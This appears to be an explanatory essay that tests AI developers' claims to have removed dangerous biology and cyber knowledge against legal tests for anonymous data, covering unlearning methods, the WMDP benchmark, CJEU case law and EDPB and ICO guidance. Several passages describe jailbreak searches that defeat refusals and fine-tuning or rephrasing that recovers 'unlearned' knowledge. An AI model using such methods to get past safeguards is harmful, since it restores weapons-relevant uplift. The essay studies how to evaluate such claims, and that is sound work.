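# Testing claims that dangerous knowledge was removed from an AI model, using the legal tests for anonymous data

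## Claims that a model no longer holds dangerous knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text. Some of that text is relevant to making a virus more transmissible, preparing a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network, and people who could not easily have found or assembled this knowledge themselves may be able to get it from a model. Developers try to prevent this, and sometimes make a removal claim, which is a statement that specified dangerous knowledge is no longer in a model, or never was. Data protection authorities and courts have for decades judged a similar claim, that a dataset is anonymous because nobody can still identify the people in it.

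Removal claims vary in strength. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, in August 2025, it wrote in the documentation that it had "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI described a procedure there but did not state its result. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made a stronger claim about an experimental model trained on filtered text. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

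Such claims can matter a great deal because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Once a model is published, nobody can recall it. Yet O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind Casper's remark, that none of the leading developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

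### How a model holds facts

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has many billions of them. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program feeds the model a passage and computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this across all the training text. A model trained on many sentences about the capital of Australia ends up with weights that make "Canberra" the likely continuation, and in that sense it holds the fact.

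*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures what happens inside a model when someone tries to make it forget, and notes that no ground truth exists for where in the weights a piece of knowledge sits. An ordinary database doesn't have this problem. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that looks facts up in a separate memory, so it could be made to forget something by deleting the entries. Methods that had to change the weights instead damaged the model's other abilities, because the facts there are entangled with one another.

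Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It uses the same procedure as the original training at a small fraction of the cost, and developers rely on it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Other people can also fine-tune a model if they can get its weights, so the form of access matters a great deal. With hosted access, a user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer keeps the weights, can screen inputs and outputs, and can replace the model quickly. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model, but only on the developer's machines and under its terms.

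Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. They can remove any filter around the model, inspect its internal activity and train it further on any text they like. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of open-weight models. OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a hostile user might.

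### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

The most familiar response to dangerous knowledge is to train the model to refuse. Developers fine-tune it on examples of refused requests, such as a request for a way to synthesise anthrax. This makes the knowledge harder to extract but leaves it in the weights, so *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classes refusal training as suppression. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal, against the model Yi-34B. In fewer than 50 steps, the search found strings of near-nonsense, and adding these to a request the model had refused made it answer. The blog post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's filtering study, argues that such suppression is only plausible where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

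Unlearning alters a trained model to try to remove particular knowledge or the influence of particular data. Ideally, the model would then behave as if the developer had retrained it from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model for every removal costs too much, so researchers look for shortcuts. Two of the best known work quite differently.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. The developer assembles a forget set of text that contains the unwanted knowledge, then adjusts the weights to raise the loss on it. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the true continuation $y$ of a text $x$; gradient ascent minimises $\log p(y \mid x)$ over the forget set. Because the probability can always get closer to zero, its logarithm can fall without limit. The weights therefore keep changing long after the model has stopped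 reproducing the text, which damages its grammar and unrelated knowledge. Developers usually add a second term to the loss to preserve the model's performance on a retain set of harmless text. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that a variant called negative preference optimisation diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, and the next layer takes those as input. RMU picks one layer, usually early in the stack, and a random direction $u$. It then fine-tunes the model so that on hazardous text the activations at that layer move towards $c \cdot u$, a vector that has nothing to do with the text, while on harmless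 text they stay close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

$$\| M_{\text{new}}(\text{hazardous}) - c \cdot u \|^2 + \alpha \, \| M_{\text{new}}(\text{harmless}) - M_{\text{old}}(\text{harmless}) \|^2$$

where $M$ stands for the activations, $c$ sets how far to push and $\alpha$ how strongly to protect everything else. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever a hazardous topic comes up. Only three layers change, and Li and colleagues concede that for this reason RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Ren and colleagues put it under suppression, alongside refusal training.

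Data filtering takes place before training. The developer excludes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms typical of risky biology and dropped every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder variant, a classifier (a small model that sorts texts) checked the flagged documents for the final phase and kept the harmless ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, also used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Filtering cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. How well its effects survive later training is unsettled. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues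 (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, spent only about 80 dollars on computing to restore what filtering had withheld from models of protein sequences.

### WMDP and the guessing level

To measure whether these methods have worked, developers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the knowledge itself would help people who want to misuse it. For example, one question is about which viral vector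 can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, using texts on biology and computer security. They also tested it on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to see what else had changed. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
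|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The chemistry score did not change because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, so even at face value the result supports a claim about only two of the three fields. For those two, they argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but the score is weaker evidence than they suggest.

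The 25% score shows only how the model responds to one form of question. A model that never learned the answers gets the same score as one that still holds them in its weights but whose processing breaks down when the topic comes up. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance, which is evidence against the simplest kind of hiding. But asking differently is sometimes enough to recover the knowledge. The experiments in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered supposedly unlearned facts, and questions that required the model to chain several facts together often recovered more than direct ones. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed a forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters,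 then failed it in Hindi's own script. Those facts came from biographies of invented people, so the result is more useful as a warning about the tests than as evidence about weapons knowledge. More recently, researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

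A model can also score at chance because it is broken. Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B and brought its accuracy on WMDP down to chance, a relative fall of 55%. Accuracy on neighbouring harmless subjects fell by 57%, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold on encyclopaedia articles. Its WMDP score is therefore no evidence that only the dangerous knowledge was removed.

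Then there is the question of what an ignorant model ought to score, and 25% is probably too low. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. Zephyr-7B after RMU, at 31.2%, did worse than a candidate who knows no biology but has noticed how people write exams. Some questions are also harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled computer-security questions did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that started at 58% and lost only what was dangerous should still get about 58% of those 20 right, and guess at the other 108:

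$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

If the model knew all 20, it would score 37%. A score of exactly 25% therefore suggests that the method removed more than it should have.

The texts that developers use for unlearning also match the questions only loosely. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a search of those texts for keywords from the correct answers found matches for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer-security ones. Many of the matches were coincidental uses of the same words. A model could therefore lose everything in the texts and still answer many of the questions. When training on those texts still lowers the score to chance, the method has presumably disabled more than the knowledge they contain.

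### The parallel with anonymous data

Li and colleagues tested RMU against two kinds of attack, with opposite results. They first ran an automated search that had broken Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps. On an RMU-treated version, the search still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. This is weak evidence that RMU is robust to this attack, because they tried only one biology question and one computer-security question. They then fine-tuned another RMU-treated model on the computer-security texts, and its score recovered. They accept that RMU does not protect open-weight models from fine-tuning, and they limit their case to hosted services, where the provider can apply unlearning just before customers get access.

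"The knowledge is gone" may have been a fair description for somebody typing into a hosted service, but it was wrong for somebody with the weights and a suitable set of texts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, defines success so that a removal claim holds only for the forms of access and attack that the evaluators tested.

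Anonymisation raises the same difficulty. It means processing data so that the people for whom it should be anonymous can no longer identify anyone it concerns. Suppose a hospital deletes the names from its admission records and passes the records to a university. A statistician there may have no way of finding out who any patient was, but a journalist who knows that a certain politician broke a leg on a certain day might quickly find the politician's row in the same file. The hospital and the AI developer both claim that nobody can recover what was removed, and whether that is true depends on who tries and what they use. Data protection law handles this by considering only the means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

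Applying that approach to dangerous knowledge is an argument by analogy, not existing law. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and a protocol for growing a pathogen is not about anyone. No regulator appears to apply anonymity tests to claims that a model has lost such knowledge. An assessor can borrow the reasoning, but a developer whose removal claim fails the tests has not broken data protection law just by failing them.

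## How the law decides that data is anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on the use of information about people, covers only personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so a company can keep such data indefinitely, sell it or publish it without having any duties under the GDPR to the people it came from. Whether the law applies therefore depends largely on what "identifiable" means. The fullest explanation is in Recital 26, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the law. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

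### Recital 26

Under Recital 26, an assessor deciding whether a person is identifiable has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) or by someone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, such as the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available when the processing happens, and technological developments. The UK kept this wording after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes it in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*.

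The recital gives one example of a means of identifying someone: singling out, which is picking one person out of a group, with or without a name. The ICO illustrates it with a table of six patients admitted to hospitals in south London with COVID-19, showing only each patient's age band and hospital area. Only one patient is in their twenties. If the table dates from the first week of the pandemic, when few young people were in hospital, a reader might connect that row with a news report and find out who the patient was. The ICO adds that a distinct row is not enough to make somebody identifiable. The assessor also has to ask what other information would let a reader link the row to the person, or act on that person without knowing their name.

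According to the ICO, organisations need to guard only against ways of identifying someone that are reasonably likely in the circumstances, not every hypothetical one. But the recital does not specify who counts as "another person" whose means must be considered. If it could be anyone in the world, then someone could almost always work out whom a record describes.

### What the Court of Justice added

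The Court of Justice of the EU has decided case by case whether data is anonymous. This account of its main judgments follows the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities.

In *Breyer* (2016), Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that websites run by the federal government stored their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that an internet provider could give a customer a different one at each connection. Only the provider could match an address to a customer. The Court held that data can be personal even if no single party has all the information needed to identify somebody. The addresses were therefore personal data for the government if it had a realistic way of getting the provider's records. German law seemed to offer one, through the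 authorities, for instance after a cyberattack. The EDPB takes from this a general rule that any way the law gives somebody to obtain the missing information counts as a means reasonably likely to be used.

In *Breyer*, the Court also limited the test. A means does not count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant because identification is impossible, would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or is prohibited by law. The Court was interpreting the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but it has repeated these limits since. The current EU standard comes from them and requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant, but not necessarily zero.

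In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court considered the skill of the people who might identify someone. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a scientist whom it accused of misusing a research grant. The release did not name her, but it mentioned her nationality and that her father worked at the university concerned, and journalists found out who she was. The EU's lower court had ruled that the press release did not make her identifiable. The Court of Justice disagreed. Press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative journalists, who can find out far more than an average person. The assessment of whether she was identifiable had to take at least their abilities into account.

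*EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) is the most important of the three judgments for a removal claim. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its handling of the bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes, a step called pseudonymisation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB kept the records that connected codes to names, and Deloitte had no access to them. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

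The SRB argued that it had no duty to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. The Court agreed that pseudonymised data is not always personal for everyone, and that a recipient with no way of finding out who wrote a comment may be holding anonymous data. But the duty to inform people about recipients applies when an organisation collects their data, and at that moment the SRB knew who the commenters were. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

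So the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, because "identifiable" describes what somebody can do with the file. The SRB could use it to identify people, but Deloitte could not. By analogy, whether a removal claim is true depends on who has access to the model and what kind of access they have.

Two qualifications apply. First, a firm that processes data on another party's instructions is judged by that party's ability to identify people. If an online shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis on its behalf, the agency holds personal data because the shop can identify the customers, even if the agency cannot. Otherwise a company could escape the law by outsourcing the work. A research institute that receives hospital records and decides for itself how to use them is judged by its own means of identifying people. Second, if a holder is reasonably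 likely to pass the data to a third party, and it cannot be ruled out that the third party has the means to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer. According to the EDPB, it also becomes personal, indirectly, for the holder who passed it on.

### The draft EU guidelines

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that they will replace a 2014 opinion once they are final. Guidelines are not law and a court can depart from them, but the authorities that make up the EDPB also enforce the GDPR.

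The first step is to determine whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous. Information can relate to somebody because of its content, or because of the purpose or effect of using it. A taxi company might collect the positions of its cars only to plan routes, but the same data shows when each driver takes a break, so it relates to the drivers.

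The EDPB says that identifying somebody means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. It gives the example of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs. If only one person is doing both, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" identifies them, even if nobody watching knows their name.

Whether a means of identification is reasonably likely to be used depends on the circumstances as a whole. The EDPB lists five objective factors:

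- **The data.** Totals are usually harder to trace to a person than individual records are. It also matters how unusual the records are, and how accurate and precise.
- **The context in which somebody releases or processes it.** This includes any effective and permanent restrictions on access.
- **Additional information.** The assessor asks what else would allow identification and how likely somebody is to obtain it.
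- **The cost and time** of obtaining that additional information, for anyone who does not already have it.
- **Technology,** both what is available at the time of processing and what is reasonably foreseeable.

The list is not exhaustive. It also differs slightly from Recital 26, which applies cost and time to identification as a whole, while the EDPB applies them to the search for additional information. The EDPB's technical discussion suggests that this is because attackers usually lack additional data, such as a list of the people in the file, rather than computing power. Most known identification techniques need few resources and run on ordinary computers, and anyone who needs more computing power can rent it fairly cheaply. The EDPB expects AI agents to make the techniques even cheaper and to speed up the search for public information. An argument that identification would cost too much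 will therefore probably weaken over time, and the EDPB recommends that assessors leave a safety margin and repeat the assessment periodically.

#### Chains of means

Identification may require things held by different parties. The EDPB describes a company that wants to share data with a business partner. The company tests the data and finds a technique that identifies people. The partner could not carry out this technique itself but could easily hire a firm that can. The technique is therefore a means reasonably likely to be used by the partner, so the data is not anonymous for the partner.

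The EDPB calls such a combination a chain of means. Somebody may buy or request additional information, rely on a method that another party controls (such as decryption), or give the data to a person who can complete the identification. The Court had reasoned similarly about vehicle identification numbers in 2023, in a dispute between the truck maker Scania and a trade association for parts dealers. A number stamped on a truck does not identify a person by itself, but it can be personal data for a dealer who has a realistic way of finding out who owns the truck. It can then also be personal data, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies the number.

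The assessor has to judge how likely the whole chain is to succeed, starting when someone for whom the data should be anonymous receives it. Every step has to succeed, so a chain cannot be more likely than its least likely step. But many chains may lead to the same person, so ruling out one proves little. The assessor must also decide which recipients to include. The EDPB counts unauthorised and malicious recipients as well as intended ones, warns against relying on a lack of motive, and accepts that illegal means may count when there is evidence of a concrete risk.

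#### The contextual and simplified approaches

An assessor can do the analysis in two ways. Under the contextual approach, they ask what each relevant party could do to identify people in the data. This follows the legal standard exactly, but the assessor has to know a lot about each party. If they overlook a database that one party can get, they will conclude that the data is anonymous when it is not. The EDPB calls this error a false positive because "anonymous" is the positive result.

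Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores the differences between parties and asks whether anybody with the necessary access and resources could identify people in the data. The assessor can then overestimate what people are likely to do and treat anonymous data as personal. This is the opposite error, a false negative, and it is safer for the people in the data.

The simplified approach is an optional precaution, not a second legal standard. Data that passes this harder test also passes the legal one, so a company can use it to show that data is anonymous. A failure does not prove that the company holds personal data, because it may depend on means that nobody is reasonably likely to use. The same reasoning would apply to a developer's removal claim. If an attack fails even when the attacker is given everything, that can support the claim, but if it succeeds, the developer's critics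 would still have to show that somebody could realistically have those means.

A controller can also use the two approaches in sequence. The EDPB describes a controller with a file of demographic and medical data. Under the simplified approach, it finds that the demographic data identifies nobody, but that somebody with certain additional medical information could identify people. The controller then switches to the contextual approach and asks which relevant parties could realistically get that information.

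Another of the EDPB's examples shows how much judgement the contextual approach can require. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knows these three details about a person, and knows that the person is in the table, may be able to learn something about their diagnosis. The institute has strong security but assumes that the table could still leak, so it considers its own authorised staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities, and anyone they might pass the table to. It leaves out the patients' friends and relatives because it judges them extremely unlikely to see the table even if it leaks. None of the people it considers would know that a particular patient was in the table.

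The assumption about friends and relatives is the weak point. The institute accepts that a hacker might steal the table and distribute it, and if the hacker put it online, a patient's neighbour could search it as easily as anyone. The EDPB says that such conclusions depend on the case and require careful reasoning. Even so, the example comes close to the false positive that the EDPB warns about, because its conclusion relies on a prediction of where stolen data will end up.

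### The three criteria

The EDPB sets three criteria for judging whether identification would succeed: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. They apply under both approaches. Data that meets all three can safely count as anonymous. If it fails any of them, it may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to investigate further.

**No Record Isolation** is met if no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person. A record here means everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so it may take up several rows of a table. The more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. The COVID-19 table above fails because four of its six patients have a combination of age band and hospital area that no other patient shares.

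One remedy is to make the data coarser until every record matches at least $k-1$ others, a property called $k$-anonymity. If the hospital removed the area from the table and gave ages only as "under 70" and "70 or over", one group would have four patients and the other two, so $k$ would be 2 and no record would be unique. But preventing isolation is not enough, because all six patients have COVID-19 and anybody who knows that a neighbour is in the table still learns the diagnosis.

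The **No Linkage** criterion concerns whether records can be matched with information about the same people elsewhere. The standard example, which the ICO also uses, is Netflix's 2006 release of film ratings by 500,000 subscribers, which the company considered anonymous. Researchers compared them with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, found the Netflix records of known users, and learned their apparent political preferences. The EDPB thinks data is likely to meet this criterion if nobody has recorded it elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same people. Answers to an opinion survey might qualify if they include no demographic details. Adding small errors to the data is less reliable because some matching techniques tolerate errors, and it is hard to know how large the errors must be to prevent a match.

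**No Inference** is met if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must rely on the data, be liable to affect the person's rights and interests, and not already be available from general knowledge or data about the population at large. Somebody who reads "Green is a popular colour" may guess that Connor likes green, but the guess comes from a fact about people in general, so the statement remains anonymous. Similarly, a bank might learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer who was never in the records. The EDPB does not count that as a breach either. Where the source of an inference is unclear, it suggests comparing what somebody can infer from the data with and without the record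 of the person the inference is about.

#### The sixth engineer's salary

Even totals can fail the No Inference criterion, as one of the EDPB's examples shows. A company publishes the total it pays to each category of employee. Its engineers together receive €550,000 a year. Its internal reports show that it has six engineers, that five of them make up the Product Engineering team, and that the team's salaries come to €480,000. Neither source gives anybody's individual pay, but a person with both can subtract:

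$$550{,}000 - 480{,}000 = 70{,}000$$

The sixth engineer earns €70,000. This inference is specific, because only one engineer works outside the team and colleagues will know who that is. It is also meaningful, because knowing the figure could affect how somebody treats the engineer, for instance in a pay negotiation, and nobody could have inferred it from what engineers typically earn.

The analysis so far follows the simplified approach, since it assumes that somebody has both sources. Under the contextual approach, the result depends on who can get the internal report. If the report is public, the published total fails the criterion for everyone. If only the finance department can read it, and there is no other way to learn its contents, the total fails for the finance department and passes for a journalist. A journalist who could easily persuade an employee to share the report would be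 a different case, because that would be a chain of means.

The precision of the figures also matters. If the company had rounded the total to the nearest €50,000, the published figure would still be €550,000, but the true total could be anything from €525,000 to €575,000, and the sixth salary anything from €45,000 to €95,000. For the EDPB, the attacker's result only has to be close enough, and the attacker confident enough, to distinguish the person and treat them differently. Whether a range of €50,000 is narrow enough depends on what someone wants to use it for.

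The attacker's confidence in the results also matters. Suppose an attacker tries to infer the salary of everyone in a large organisation and gets only one right, but cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not regard this as a breach. If the attacker could tell, that one success would be enough for a breach. A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, although some people may have more protection than others. A low average success rate therefore does not by itself show that a dataset is anonymous, since a technique that works on only one person in a thousand still identifies that person.

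When data fails a criterion, the assessor looks at what the failure makes possible. If somebody can link two datasets, for example, the assessor checks whether the combined data identifies anyone directly. If it does not, the assessor tests the combined data against all three criteria again, and it can still count as anonymous if it passes.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The ICO uses a similar legal standard but recommends a more concrete way of applying it. Its March 2025 guidance describes anonymisation as reducing the likelihood of identification until it is "sufficiently remote". To check this, an organisation must consider what a motivated intruder could do. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals about access to information in the UK, also uses the motivated intruder test.

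A motivated intruder is somebody who wants to identify a person from supposedly anonymous data. The organisation should assume that the intruder is reasonably competent, has appropriate resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and uses investigative techniques. These might include questioning people who know the person or advertising for information. The ICO gives journalists, estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies and researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation as examples of possible intruders. It lists the electoral roll, social media, newspaper archives and AI chatbots among the sources they might consult.

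This intruder is more capable than a casual reader but does not start out as a specialist. For more valuable data, such as financial records or confidential files, the ICO tells organisations to consider intruders with better tools and more resources, who may have specialist knowledge or commit crimes to get access. The intruder may also know things that no public source contains. For example, most people could learn little from a mark on a crime map, but a relative of the victim might recognise the incident.

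The intruder must reach a degree of certainty, so a lucky guess does not count. The ICO's example is a bike-sharing service that publishes the total distance each bike has travelled, with small random errors added. Someone who knows a keen cyclist may guess that the cyclist contributed to one of the high totals, but the guess would be nearly impossible to confirm because many bikes have similar totals.

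An organisation can carry out the test itself or hire outsiders, such as people with ethical hacking experience, who may think of methods and data sources that its own staff have missed. How strict the assessment must be also depends on how the organisation releases the data. Public release calls for a very robust approach, because the data is almost impossible to withdraw if somebody later identifies the people in it. If the organisation releases the data only to a known group, it can limit access and attach conditions, but it must still consider outsiders who might break in. Publishing a model's weights is like public release, while a hosted service is closer to controlled access.

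Testing against one standard intruder is easier than surveying everyone who might ever get the data. An organisation can give the file to a competent person for a fixed amount of time and see whether they can identify anyone. But a failed attempt is evidence about one person's skill and effort on that occasion, so an organisation that chooses a weak tester or allows too little time may mistake the failure for anonymity.

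Whether data counts as anonymous can also change while the data stays much the same. The ICO describes a public authority that receives a request every year for statistics about the participants in one of its programmes. For three years it decides that the figures are anonymous and releases them. In the fourth year it refuses, because there are fewer participants, a widely reported event has given people a reason to identify them, and the press has published more information about the programme.

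### Expert determination in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) contains a comparable test for health records. A hospital or insurer can treat records as de-identified if an expert with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge determines that the risk of identification is "very small", a term the rule doesn't define numerically. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the records, alone or together with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results.

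The US rule places more weight on who does the assessing than the European texts do. Its reference to anticipated recipients also appears narrower than the EDPB's approach, since few hospitals would count a thief as one. Organisations that do not want to pay an expert can instead use Safe Harbor, which requires them to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and most dates, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. This is much easier to check, but a list of things to delete takes little account of what a particular recipient knows, and a record without any of the 18 identifiers can still describe an unusual patient.

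### Possible changes to the EU test

The EDPB's draft guidelines were open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The UK guidance may also change, because the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025.

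A more fundamental change has been under discussion in the EU since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted to add to the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) that information is not personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if somebody else could identify them. The accompanying recital, included in a March 2026 drafting paper published by the Council of the EU (2026), states that the existence of additional information does not make pseudonymised data personal "in all cases and for every person or entity".

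The Commission presented this as a way of taking account of *EDPS v SRB* (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026), and much of it resembles what the Court held. But the Commission's text also provided that data would not become personal for an organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify somebody. That is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's reading of the case law, under which passing data to such a recipient makes it personal for the sender as well. The change would have removed an important link from the chains of means. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the new definition in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, head of the EDPS, said that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

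The member states also opposed the Commission's new definition. A compromise text of 20 February 2026 removed it, and on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) a negotiating position that would keep the existing definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council would also add wording on pseudonymisation and on when somebody is identifiable. Part of the dispute could therefore resume over that wording.

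The Council and the European Parliament cannot start negotiating until Parliament has agreed its own position, and that may take some time. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026) of members of Parliament. In December 2026 the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks within Parliament had paused because of divisions in its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. For now, the existing definition, Recital 26 and the Court's judgments still apply.

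## Trained models under the anonymity test

A trained model is harder to assess for anonymity than a table of records, because nobody can open the weights and look up a name. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December. National authorities must decide case by case, using the same standard as for other data. This is the closest that European regulators have come to judging a removal claim, although the Opinion concerns only information about people.

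### What the Opinion requires

If a developer fine-tunes a model on one person's voice recordings so that it can imitate them, the model clearly cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to supply information about that person. According to the EDPB, even in a model with no such purpose, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters (the weights). The weights may look nothing like the original records and still retain information that somebody can extract. This information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read the weights, because the way a computer encodes information doesn't change whom it is about.

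The EDPB distinguishes two ways of getting personal data out of a model. Someone with direct access, such as a person who has downloaded the weights, may extract it from the model itself with little or no querying. Someone who only sends queries may obtain it from the output, deliberately or by accident. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each is insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The assessment should cover direct access even when the developer has added protections around the model, such as an output filter.

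As with a dataset, the likelihood must be insignificant for every person whose data went into the training. The assessor uses largely the same objective factors to decide which means to consider, but also looks at the model itself and the training procedure. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. Models rarely contain separate records that someone could isolate or link, but it may still be possible to infer personal data from the statistical relationships in the weights.

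The amount of testing a model needs depends partly on who can access it. If a developer publishes a model, an unknown number of people can attack it with an unknown range of methods. If only a company's employees can use it, fewer attack scenarios are realistic, and the EDPB accepts that authorities may require different levels of testing and resistance to attack. The company must still consider whether outsiders could gain access and what would happen if somebody disclosed the model. For example, a hospital might train a model on patients' letters for its own doctors. It would have to test what a doctor could learn by typing questions, and ask whether a departing employee could copy the weights. If it later published the same weights, those tests would no longer be enough.

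### The Hamburg authority's objection

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that language models store no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to keeping one on a server. The GDPR still applies to training on personal data and to output about people.

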